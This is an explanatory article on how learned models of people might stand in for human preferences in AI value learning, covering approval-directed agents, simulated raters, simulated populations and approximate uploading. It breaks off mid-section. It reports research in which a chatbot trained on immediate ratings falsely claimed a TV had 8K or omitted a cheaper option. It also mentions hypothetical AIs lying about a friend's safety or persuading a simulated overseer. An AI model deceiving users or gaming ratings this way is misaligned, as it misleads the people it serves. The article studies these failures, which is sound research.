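# Learned models of people as stand-ins for human preferences in AI value learning

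## What is a learned model of a person, and why would an AI consult one about values?

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from evidence, such as their choices, ratings and answers to questions, rather than following a goal that programmers wrote by hand. It is one approach to AI alignment, the research field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. One possible source of evidence is a learned model of a person, which is software that learns from data about somebody and then answers questions as that person would. An AI that cannot tell whether its user would approve of a plan could ask the model instead of the user.

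Hand-written goals tend to fail in ways their programmers do not foresee. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) gives the example of a very capable machine told to cure cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. Programmers can prohibit the bad plans they have thought of, but the machine will still search for whichever remaining plan scores best. Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in video. Writing a formal test for "cat" is hopeless, so engineers train a recogniser on examples, and value learning applies the same approach to goals. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues also consider it close to impossible to write a complete general-purpose goal by hand.

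Evidence about people's values has to come from people, who are slow and expensive to consult. Some theorists deliberately set this problem aside. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* asks only how one might define the right behaviour in principle, so it allows unlimited questions to a human. But a working system has a budget, and human judgements cost far more than an AI model's. Lambert's textbook on training language models with human ratings, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one human judgement at around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of an AI model's judgement at under a cent.

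Consulting a model can also avoid the delay of waiting for a person. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed in 2012 to define an AI's goal through a model of a person, describes a system that needs approval for each action. The system asks a human overseer in a small, randomly chosen share of cases, perhaps one in 100,000. Otherwise it predicts what the overseer would have replied and acts on the prediction. One overseer can therefore cover many machines and take hours over each question that does arrive, so the system predicts a considered reply.

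*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) points out that people care about far more than they ever get to show through their actions. Even with more money and patience, an AI would have to predict the rest from a limited sample. Soares notes that any question the system puts to its operator will also affect the operator in some way. Asking a model of the operator instead avoids affecting the real person.

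### Answers as probabilities

A person model is a learned generative model that takes a question or situation and produces an answer meant to be the one a particular person, or kind of person, would give. The person it copies is called the target person. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, distinguishes an AI that acts for a person from one that stands in as the person. An assistant that books someone's flights acts for them and succeeds if they feel well served. Because a person model stands in as the person, its success depends on whether its answers match what they would really say or do, including their bad decisions.

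Suppose a nurse, Dana, has two job offers. Offer A pays more but is at a hospital an hour from her home. Offer B pays less but is ten minutes away. The question x is "Which offer would you take?", and the answer y is either A or B. If someone could ask her on many ordinary days, with no memory of the earlier occasions, she would sometimes say A and sometimes B. The probability that the target person, here Dana, gives answer y to question x is p(y|x), and the probability that the model does is q(y|x). For either one, the probabilities of all the possible answers to x make up the response distribution. Suppose that p(A|x) is 0.6 and q(A|x) is 0.7. An AI that consults the model isn't given either number. It receives answers drawn from q, such as A, A, B, A, and has to estimate q from them, with no direct access to p.

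Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use almost the same set-up, with one conditional distribution for the person and another for the model. They call the model a clone when the two distributions are equal for every situation and every possible utterance. They find this too strict a test of a good representative, because a model can convey somebody's position without copying their wording. They also find it too lax, because small mismatches can build up over a long exchange. The strictness hardly matters for Dana's question, because the answer is a single letter. When y is a paragraph of advice or complaint, someone has to decide which features of the paragraph count.

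### What goes into the model

Person models differ in what they are built from. The oldest idea is the imitator. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that receives a question in ordinary language and returns the sort of answer one particular human would give, after training on a large record of that human's past questions and answers. An imitator of Dana would therefore need many of Dana's own answers. Jarrett and colleagues build a version of this by fine-tuning language models, or training existing models further on new data, to write as individual participants in discussions of contested British political questions.

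A method that needs fewer resources is to leave the language model unchanged and describe the person in the prompt, the text the model reads before it responds. A line of demographic facts represents a type of person, while extensive data about one real, identified individual produces a digital twin. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) describes twins of more than 1,000 Americans, each of whom sat for a two-hour interview. When a researcher queries a twin, the software inserts the whole interview transcript into the prompt, with an instruction to imitate the interviewee. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, instead build twins from a long-running German household survey, and they try both a written summary of each person and the raw survey questions and answers. They also point out that researchers can combine twins into any group but can't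 recover individuals from a model of a group such as "women in their forties". This is a strong reason for an AI that serves Dana in particular to prefer a twin.

A generic rater models a pool of people rather than one individual. Companies that train chatbots pay people to judge which of two replies is better, and a language model can take over the judging. Stanford CRFM's *alpaca farm* (2023) simulates such raters with 13 different prompts spread over several commercial language models. It adds random noise so that the simulated judgements vary as hired raters' judgements do. For a generic rater, p(y|x) instead means the chance that a rater picked at random from the pool gives answer y. A value of 0.6 for A might come from a pool in which every rater chooses A 60% of the time, or from one in which six raters in ten always choose A and the other four never do. In the second case, the average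 would badly mislead an AI that serves someone who never chooses A.

All of these models return an answer. A reward model, the usual tool for training AI systems on human preferences, returns a score. In the standard form that Lambert describes, the reward model is a language model with an extra output layer. It takes a prompt and a candidate reply and produces a single number r, and developers train it on pairs of replies in which somebody preferred one to the other. The scores translate into choices through the formula

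P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If a reward model gave offer A a score of 1.4 and offer B a score of 1.0, the gap of 0.4 would mean a 60% chance of choosing A. A reward model therefore implies a response distribution, but only for questions about which of two things is better. It can't predict what Dana would want to know before deciding, or whether she would rather turn both jobs down. Its zero point is also arbitrary, since adding ten to every score changes no prediction. (In writing on reward models, y usually stands for the AI's reply being judged, but here it always stands for the person's answer.) A developer can use the two tools together by fitting a reward model to a person model's answers.

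### Why the answers are random

Part of the randomness comes from the person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), some participants returned after three days to compare the same pairs of AI replies without seeing their earlier choices, and they often chose differently. Moral judgements are unstable too, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) links the instability to how hard the scenario is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes an explanation from survey research. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a chatbot on human ratings.) On many topics, a person has a mixture of considerations rather than a single view. A question brings some of these to mind and the person answers based on them, but on another day different ones come to mind. For example, Dana says A just after the rent goes up, but B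 just after an hour in traffic.

Missing information adds to it. Write s for Dana's state on the day of the question. Her response distribution is then an average over her states:

p(y|x) = Σₛ P(s) · p(y|x, s).

Suppose Dana feels rested on 60% of days, and says A with probability 0.8 on those days and 0.3 on the others. Her average probability of saying A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. A model with no data on how she slept can do no better than predict 0.6 every day, although her actual probability on any given day is either 0.8 or 0.3. More data about Dana would narrow such gaps but not close them. Kinzinger and Hartmann accept that no set of inputs fully captures a person, and they require only that a twin be close enough to be useful.

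A language model generates text in small pieces. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can instead have the software always take the most likely piece. A model choosing between A and B with probabilities of 70% and 30% would then answer A every time, and the AI consulting it could not tell from the answers how close the choice was.

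The model's output probability does not distinguish between these sources of randomness, which is a problem for value learning. A q(A|x) of 0.7 could mean that Dana wavers and says A on about seven days in ten. It could also mean that, of all the people who fit the data on Dana, seven in ten would always say A and three in ten would always say B, and the data are not enough to determine which kind she is. An AI should treat these cases differently, because asking Dana once would resolve the second but in the first would only produce an answer that might change the next day.

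### Three ways to be wrong about Dana's job

Suppose the AI asks the model Dana's question n times, and let f be the share of answers that favour A. The AI's error about how Dana would answer splits into two parts:

f − p(A|x) = [f − q(A|x)] + [q(A|x) − p(A|x)].

The first bracket is sampling noise, which arises because the AI has drawn only finitely many answers. For independent draws, its typical size is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is short for q(A|x) and n is the number of draws. With q at 0.7, that is about 14 percentage points for ten draws and 1.4 points for a thousand. With ten draws, most of the answers would favour B about one time in twenty, even though the model gives A a probability of 0.7. The AI can reduce this error by drawing more answers from the model, which takes little compute.

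The second bracket is model error, here 0.7 − 0.6, or ten points too many in favour of A. Perhaps Dana's interview never covered how much she hates driving at night. Only information about the real Dana can reduce this error, so a million further draws would not change it. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) make the same separation for simulated surveys in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* They warn that if it is ignored, a huge number of synthetic answers gives a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. Lambert's rule of thumb for training data, which fits here, is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements have little noise and more bias.

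One failure that the equation doesn't capture remains even if q equals p exactly and the AI can draw as many answers as it likes. The AI then knows that Dana would say A 60% of the time, but not whether A is the job she would be glad to have. She may say A because two salaries are easy to compare, while a year of commuting is hard to picture. She may think an ambitious nurse ought to say A, or have a false belief about staffing on the ward. In each case the model reproduces her answer accurately, but the answer doesn't express what she values. Soares has a starker example, in which a person's friend must go into hiding. The AI could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that the friend is safe, and spend the savings on making the person's life better. Someone who trusted the report might well prefer that outcome, but most people would be appalled if they knew the facts.

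Christiano's essay for Arbital makes nearly the same distinction. He argues that when the predictor is strong, any failure of the system is either a failure of prediction or one that would also have happened with the real human in charge. Copying the human more accurately helps only with failures of prediction.

How often people's answers differ from their values depends on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues sort human raters' answers into genuine preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, artefacts of how the question was asked, and "non-attitudes", where a person with no opinion replies out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Clear differences in quality tend to produce genuine preferences, while the other kinds of answer arise mostly with unfamiliar or value-laden questions. Consistency is only partial evidence of a genuine preference, because a rater who always reads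 "helpful" as "informative" will consistently answer the wrong question. On topics where people have few settled views, such as the household energy choices that Fell studies, it can be hard to tell whether a model's output reflects a person's preference or helps to form it.

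## How would a value-learning system use such a model?

How accurate a person model has to be, and on which questions, depends on how the value-learning system uses it. The system could use Dana's model to predict which job she would take, or what she would want for the world after centuries of thought. It could also train another AI on these predictions and then never use the model again.

### Letting the model deliberate

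In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) made one of the earliest proposals, and the most demanding. He tried to define a goal for an AI precisely without writing down anything that people value. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by giving a method for finding it out.

The method starts from a record of what reaches one person's senses and what they do in response. H is the simplest program that reproduces this record, which makes it a person model. The definition lets H use T, an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory, for as long as it likes. H might build itself a comfortable place to live, create colleagues to work with, or simulate worlds like Earth to see what the AI does in them. Eventually H outputs a number U that scores the outcome, and the AI's goal is to maximize U.

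The AI only has to form beliefs about what U would be; nobody has to build T or run H. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post on the proposal, likens U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute. However, mathematicians have a theorem that gives a good estimate of that number, and nobody has a comparable theorem for H.

The online discussion of Christiano's post, *formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), was largely about this point. The argument for the proposal was that an AI could work out that torturing people would give a low U, since humans can already work that out. One commenter replied by supposing that the definition of H contained only a cryptographic hash of the person's brain data, a short code from which nobody can practically recover the data. This definition would still pick out the same H, but an AI could learn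 nothing about torture from it. So the AI needs usable knowledge of people as well as a precise definition of a person. It might get this knowledge by borrowing people's models of each other or by asking them.

H might also change. Christiano conceded in the same discussion that a person who found they had unlimited computers would realise the situation was hypothetical, and might then care more about hypothetical people. Other commenters worried that early choices about the setting would shape everything that followed, or that a person with total control of their surroundings would put off the task forever. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that every simplification in H is a moral decision. A modeller might leave out hunger because it makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, but experiencing hunger is also part of why people sympathise with the hungry. Somebody also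 has to decide whose brain to model, at what age, and how long to let it think.

Another problem is that the AI can't compute U exactly, even if H is a good model and its setting is harmless. It has to approximate U, and it's unclear what would make an approximation of a very long deliberation correct. The standard is clear for the question about Dana's job, because anyone could find the model's error by asking her often enough. A long deliberation gives H many more chances to err. Suppose that on each simulated day there is a one in 10,000 chance that H departs from the real person's thinking on some important point. The chance of getting through a hundred years without a departure is 0.9999^36,500, or under 3%. Some departures would be harmless, and perhaps people who reflect for long enough tend to arrive at the same values anyway. But identifying the harmless departures would require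 already knowing what matters, which the deliberation was supposed to settle.

Christiano's response to this objection is that the AI should treat U as unknown and choose the action with the highest expected U, rather than guess the outcome and act on the guess. Suppose a plan to remake society has a 50% chance of scoring 1 and a 50% chance of scoring 0, while keeping people safe until they have made up their minds would score 0.8 either way. The expected values are 0.5 and 0.8, so the AI waits. This is a sensible rule under uncertainty, and it makes the AI cautious when the stakes are unclear. But it doesn't show that the AI's probabilities are any good, and we can't check them against a real result because no such deliberation will ever finish.

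Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a later attempt to specify a person's considered judgement. A person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how she would answer questions. The imitated person has the same kind of machine, and so on without end. No one in the chain has to think for centuries, but the definition still requires perfect imitation. Christiano never regarded the 2012 version as adequate, and in his abstract he claims only that it was the first precise goal to clear a "not terrible" bar. He has since leaned towards having an AI protect real people while they think and then act on what they conclude. He expects this to be safer and easier to implement.

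### Rating one action at a time

In 2014 Christiano proposed a use that needs hours of predicted thought instead of centuries. An approval-directed agent estimates, for each action a that it could take next, the rating R(a) that its overseer would give after considering the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

a* = argmaxₐ E[R(a)].

To do this with a person model, the system describes each action to it, draws several ratings and averages them. Suppose Dana's assistant could accept offer A for her, accept offer B, or ask her this evening. If the average ratings are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, it asks her. Christiano relies on the option of asking to deal with an AI that doesn't understand its overseer well, because such an AI only has to predict that the overseer would approve of being consulted.

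The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake, as well as which action is best. In Christiano's example, an AI is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It assigns a 1% chance to the bridge collapsing, and it expects the overseer to know whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the AI crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.999 to a detour and 0 to a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour has 0.999, so the AI takes the detour. A person model that always ranked actions correctly could therefore still lead the AI to cross if the gaps between its ratings were wrong.

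The system predicts what someone would say after a few hours at their desk, which is much easier than predicting what they would say after a century and leaves less room for their values to change. People can also check the predictions. In the Arbital scheme where a human reviews a small random share of cases, each review gives a real rating to compare with the predicted one. Christiano also expects mistakes to be mild. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent does a mediocre job, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it aggressively and hide the problem.

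The drawback is that the overseer's judgement limits the agent. An approval-directed chess program plays moves that look good to its overseer, even if it could find better ones. The agent also always takes the highest-scoring action, so an error in that action's score does more damage than an error in another's. A search through long sequences of actions could find a description that persuades the simulated overseer to approve. Rating single steps makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

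### Labelling data for another system

Developers already use simulated raters to produce training data. A person model chooses between the replies in thousands of pairs generated by a chatbot. Developers then fit a reward model to those choices and train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 Stanford simulator, let researchers test training methods this way without hiring human raters. However, its labels needed added noise to reproduce the decline in reply quality that occurs when a chatbot is trained too much on real ratings.

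One wrong label does little harm, because thousands of others outweigh it. A consistent bias is worse, because the chatbot learns it and repeats it in its answers to every user, even though the person model is no longer used after release.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that a great deal depends on when the rater answers. They simulated customers who consult a shop's chatbot before buying. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask. In one case the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while option B costs $1,010 and has no resolution listed. A chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it.

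Liang and colleagues scored how well customers really did, and the raters never saw this score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so C would score 1 and A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds one step to the pipeline. After the simulated customer chooses, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the discovery that the television isn't 8K. The rater says which shop gave better service only after this step.

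Llama-3.1-70B simulated the rater in both conditions, and each task used 11,000 comparisons. With immediate ratings, a small chatbot averaged a satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true score was −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the true score rose to 0.18. When the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the consequences instead of the large model, the true score was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that errors in the simulated outcome don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot therefore can't improve its rating by making the simulation less accurate, whereas it can improve an immediate rating by raising false hopes.

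The effect also appeared in a study with 200 real people. At first, they rated the two kinds of chatbot nearly equally, giving the immediate-feedback chatbot 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight chatbot 3.69. After participants learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 3.71 for the hindsight chatbot. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 23% for the hindsight chatbot.

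This is good evidence that a better question can get more useful answers from the same person model, but weaker evidence about how faithful the model was. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated rater with people, and its preferred shop matched the human majority in all ten scenarios they tried. But a rater that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten about one time in eighteen. The prompt also stated the customer's requirement, so the model never had to work out what anybody wanted. And hindsight covers only what the rater sees. In one failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot called a $950 machine the only suitable one although a $770 machine also qualified. The simulated consequences covered only the machine the customer bought, so they didn't reveal that the chatbot had left out the cheaper one.

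*RLHS* trains for a typical customer. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead use simulated people as a starting point for serving a particular person. Their assistant acts without waiting for a command, for instance by offering a reminder, and has to learn when this is welcome. They simulated a week of daily activities for 1,000 personas that match US census data, and sorted the resulting preferences into five categories: timing, which areas of life take priority, how much the assistant may do without asking, communication style, and how behaviour should vary with the setting. The assistant first trains on this population. It then adapts to its owner on the owner's device, using simple feedback to shift the network's internal activity without changing its trained weights.

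The simulated population only needs to vary in roughly the same ways as real users. No single persona has to match a real person, because the assistant learns the details from its owner's feedback. In a study with 34 participants, people more often preferred the personalised assistant's replies, and they reported more satisfaction and trust as it adapted over several sessions. The sample was small, and the study used simulated phone scenarios rather than participants' daily phone use. Still, the design doesn't require a very accurate person model, because users can correct a wrong first guess, such as one about their bedtime.

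### Giving a population its share of the answers

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies a chatbot that keeps minority views in its answers instead of averaging them away. When a user asks about a contested topic, such as whether a country should have compulsory military service, the chatbot identifies a relevant population and puts the question to simulations of its members. It then writes a reply that covers the range of views it received. Querying thousands of simulations would be too slow for a working chatbot, so a component called a router picks a few, perhaps ten out of a thousand.

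The ten chosen responses should represent everyone fairly. Kraiczy and colleagues make this precise with a condition from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. With a thousand people and ten places, every 100 people have a claim to one place. If 300 people all value the same response that the router left out, each by at least a certain amount, then at least three of the ten chosen responses must each be worth that much to someone in the group. If 60% of people always favour one side and 40% the other, the smaller side would get about four of the ten places.

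A procedure much like an auction achieves this. Each of the thousand people starts with one unit of money, and a place costs 100 units. The router begins with a very high standard for approving a response and gradually lowers it. As soon as the people who approve of a response can jointly afford a place, they buy one for it. This leaves them less money for further places, so a majority can't buy all ten.

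The main formal result concerns how many people the developers have to simulate in the first place. For a population of N people and k places, it is enough to take a random sample of size

m = (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2kN / δ).

δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and ε is the extra share of the population that a group needs before the guarantee covers it. With k = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, a group needs 13% of the population, instead of 10%, to be guaranteed one place. The formula gives a sample of about 14,200 for a country of 340 million and about 16,000 for a world of 8 billion. (The paper prints about 9,000 for the world, which is the formula's result for ε = 0.04.) The sample grows slowly with the population because N appears only inside a logarithm.

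The theorem assumes that every simulation is perfect. Even then, its guarantee about how well the chosen responses suit a group can be weaker for the full population than for the sample. Kraiczy and colleagues represent each person's preferences on a question, and each possible response, as directions in space. A response's value to a person is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so a perfect match has a value of 1. If β is the widest angle between any member of a group and the response the group wants, the guaranteed angle can widen from β for the sample to 4β for the full population.

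Separate theorems deal with imperfect simulations, and they cover only the people in the sample. Let α be the largest angle between any sampled person's preferences and what their simulation says. If the router can read people's preferences directly but has to use imperfect simulations for the responses, the guaranteed angle within the sample grows from β to

α + β + min(α, β).

If β is 20 degrees and α is 10, the guaranteed angle grows from 20 degrees to 40, and the guaranteed value falls from 0.94 to 0.77. In practice the router can't read preferences, so it has to predict what each simulation would say. If those predictions are off by up to η, the angle becomes β + 2α + 4η. An η of 5 degrees raises the angle to 60 degrees and lowers the guaranteed value to 0.5. α is a form of model error, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Because α is the largest gap for any person in the sample, one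 badly simulated person weakens the guarantee for everyone.

Kraiczy and colleagues tested their router on simulations of 310 Americans who had discussed the campus protests of 2024, and of Reddit users who judge strangers' personal disputes. It met the fairness condition more often than random selection or a standard clustering method, for every number of places from three to ten. But they had no access to the real people's preferences, so they measured fairness towards the simulations and treated α as zero. The results show that a few simulations can represent many others, but not whether the simulations represent the public. The paper leaves the final step, merging the responses into one reply, for later work.

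### Making the model the agent

In all the designs described so far, the person model advises or trains something else. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, proposes putting the model in charge. Wyeth starts with a thought experiment in which somebody scans your brain and runs the copy at high speed. The copy would be more capable than you and would probably still care about the things you care about. Wyeth suspects that this is essentially the only way to get a smarter agent that shares a person's values. On this view, an AI that learned someone's preferences well enough by any other route would end up containing an emulation of that person.

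Nobody can scan a brain in that way yet, so the proposal is to learn the copy gradually. Developers would record a person's actions and their circumstances, and train a model to predict the actions. Predicting a person is harder than being that person, because a predictor has to assign probabilities to everything the person might do, while the person only has to do one thing. A model that predicts well might therefore be smarter than the person and work quite differently inside, so it could match the person in familiar situations and diverge in new ones. Wyeth proposes making prediction easier by giving the model rich data from the person's brain. If that data were very recent, the model could read off a decision the person had already made, so as training goes on, developers would supply data recorded longer and longer before each action.

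The proposal depends on a condition that Wyeth calls its biggest obstacle. The data that the model receives must screen off the outside world. In other words, once the model has the data, further facts about the world should not help it predict what the person does next:

P(action | data, world) = P(action | data).

Suppose the model is learning to predict what Dana says on the phone to her sister. If the data include everything the sister says, the model only has to learn about Dana. If they leave out the sister's side, the model has to infer what the sister just said. It will then get better at predicting Dana by learning to model her sister, the hospital and the local news, which would make it a model of much more than one person. Meeting the condition would take a very carefully controlled learning setting, and Wyeth is unsure how hard that would be to arrange.

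Wyeth also insists on training the model from scratch, so that it doesn't start out much smarter than the person. The simulated raters and populations described above instead begin with a large language model, which already contains a great deal of information about the world and other people that a model trained from scratch would initially lack. Wyeth expects emulations to use extra computing power less effectively than AI systems trained in the usual way, so emulations might be unable to compete unless somebody paused the more dangerous kinds of development.

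The thought experiment does not fully support the proposal, because it concerns an exact copy. The plan would for a long time produce an inexact one, which would have to act sensibly while accepting correction. Even an exact copy drifts away from the original once their experiences differ, unless it keeps studying the original. Wyeth thinks near-perfect alignment between copy and original is possible for some people but not all. The proposal is an untested sketch. It requires the broadest fidelity of the five designs, because the model has to decide as the person would in situations the person has never faced, with nobody else in the system to overrule it.

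### The five designs side by side

| Design | Question asked of the model | Number of queries | Distance from the training data | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical deliberation | What would you value after thinking for as long as you like? | One, which the AI reasons about but never runs | Very large, since nobody has lived through anything similar | Could affect everything the AI does, and nobody could detect it by checking the result |
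| Approval | How would you rate this action after some hours of thought? | One or more for each possible action, at every decision | Small for everyday actions, larger for unfamiliar ones | Usually one bad action, which the overseer can correct |
| Simulated raters | Which of these two replies is better? | Thousands before release, none afterwards | Small at first, growing as the chatbot's replies change | A consistent bias reaches every user until someone retrains the chatbot |
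| Simulated population | What do you think about this issue? | About three to ten for each user's question | Moderate, as the topic may be missing from a person's record | A group's view goes missing or comes out wrong in a reply |
| Approximate uploading | What would you do now? | Continuous, because the model makes every decision | Grows the longer and faster the copy runs | An agent with somewhat different values is in control |

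## If the model were perfect, would its answers reveal what the person values?

Suppose q equals p for every question and the AI can draw unlimited answers. It can then find out exactly how Dana's 60% preference for offer A would change if the pay rose or the commute got shorter. But it still has to work out which job would serve her better, given what she cares about.

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy leaves people better off. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Danish car taxes. Denmark had long taxed new cars heavily, so past data could not show what a lower tax would do. The researchers estimated what drivers wanted from a car and calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most Danes. A perfect model of every driver could have predicted what people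 would buy under the new taxes, but to say who benefits, economists also need an assumption about how purchases relate to what drivers want.

### One answer, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an observer can't infer a person's values from behaviour alone. They split a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and contains all of the person's good sense and biases. They assume that the observer can already predict every action, as an AI with a perfect model of the person could.

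For Dana's two offers, a simple planner is

p(A|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k·d + b))).

Here d is the value of A to Dana minus the value of B. The number k measures how closely her answers follow her values, and b is a push towards A that has nothing to do with her values, such as the ease of comparing two salaries. For the probability to be 0.6, k·d + b has to be about 0.4. Many combinations satisfy this:

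| How Dana gets from values to answers | k | b | Value of A minus value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibly, with some noise | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sensibly, with ten times as much noise | 0.1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Sensibly, but the salary figures push her towards A | 1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| In reverse, favouring the job she values less | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Without regard to her values | 0 | 0.4 | Anything |

Every row predicts that Dana will say A 60% of the time, so sampling another million answers from the model wouldn't show which row is right. But an AI that assumed she answers sensibly would accept A for her, while one that allowed for the salary figures' influence on her answers would accept B.

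Asking different questions helps only a little. If the AI left out the salary figures and Dana's answer changed, it would learn that the figures affect her answer, but not whether she wants the money or the numbers just draw her attention. The reversed explanation also fits her answers to any set of questions, because reversing both the values and the planner leaves those answers the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour is enough to show this. An AI that can't rule out any reward also can't protect itself by choosing a cautious plan, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the worst loss possible.

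When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here. One very short explanation is that the person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Another is that they want nothing and act by reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that a sensible explanation has to be longer, because it records details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing a sensible explanation adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. All of these results assume a reasonable programming language, though the argument about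 reversal depends very little on which language is used.

Some ambiguity would remain even if Dana were perfectly rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives a family of rewards that lead to the same choices. For example, a reward might give extra credit for entering a situation and take an equivalent amount away on leaving it, so that no plan gains overall. Observing a rational person in enough different environments would resolve this ambiguity, so it is less serious than Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity about biases, which can persist however many environments the observer sees.

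### Trying to learn the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn a person's planner and reward together. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people gave in to a small reward nearby, some looked only a few steps ahead, some misjudged the risk of slipping off course, and others had no bias. Half of all the simulated people also acted with random noise. The researchers then had an optimal planner pursue the reward that the network had inferred, and measured what share of the available real reward it collected.

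When the network was free to fit any planner and any reward, the share was about 3%. Shah told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI alignment research, that a random guess at the reward would score about zero on average. The share rose to 86% when the network started as a copy of an optimal planner and then adjusted to the person. It was 90% when the researchers supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples. Assuming everybody was perfectly rational gave 67%, and assuming they were rational with random noise gave 80%.

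The freely fitted network nevertheless predicted behaviour better. For a person with no bias or noise, it predicted 72% of moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the network that started from an optimal planner. A developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were worthless.

Learning the planner also lost some reward, because a neural network only approximates planning. For the same unbiased person, an exact planner collected 98% of the reward and the learned ones about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Shah told Filan that it now seems reasonable to simply assume that people choose better options more often. But an AI relying on this assumption will treat a mistake that somebody makes every time as something they want. The experiments used artificial people with a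 few known biases, so they don't show how well any of these methods would work on Dana.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Both successful networks relied on the assumption that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This alone doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, since someone could consistently plan for the opposite of what they want. To rule it out, the AI must also assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want, or it must know what the person wants in some cases.

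The second option is practical for Dana. The AI can ask her model to choose between offer A and the same job with $5,000 less pay. The model picks the higher pay almost every time, and since nearly everyone would rather have the money, the AI can conclude that Dana isn't planning in reverse. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets for a similar reason. For anyone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, which is not generally true of money.

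Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a reasonable choice and nobody can deduce them from behaviour alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about who is acting irrationally. An AI could therefore ask Dana's model whether she would regard her own choice as a mistake. The reply is also behaviour, so treating it as sincere requires another assumption, though a mild one. A more practical difficulty is that people's judgements of their own rationality depend on their history and on how the issue is framed.

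When people are competent, even a rough assumption about how they choose works well. Rawat and Rust describe a model of travellers' route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Drivers mostly know their roads and want to reach their destination. Assuming competence is much less safe when someone chooses a job they have never done.

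A known bias can even make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can head for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows the person is an optimist can infer their preference.

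### Approving the wrong outcome

Dana may also answer badly because she has a false belief. Suppose the recruiter for A told her the ward is fully staffed, but a third of the posts are empty. Her perfect copy has the same belief, so it approves of A as often as she does.

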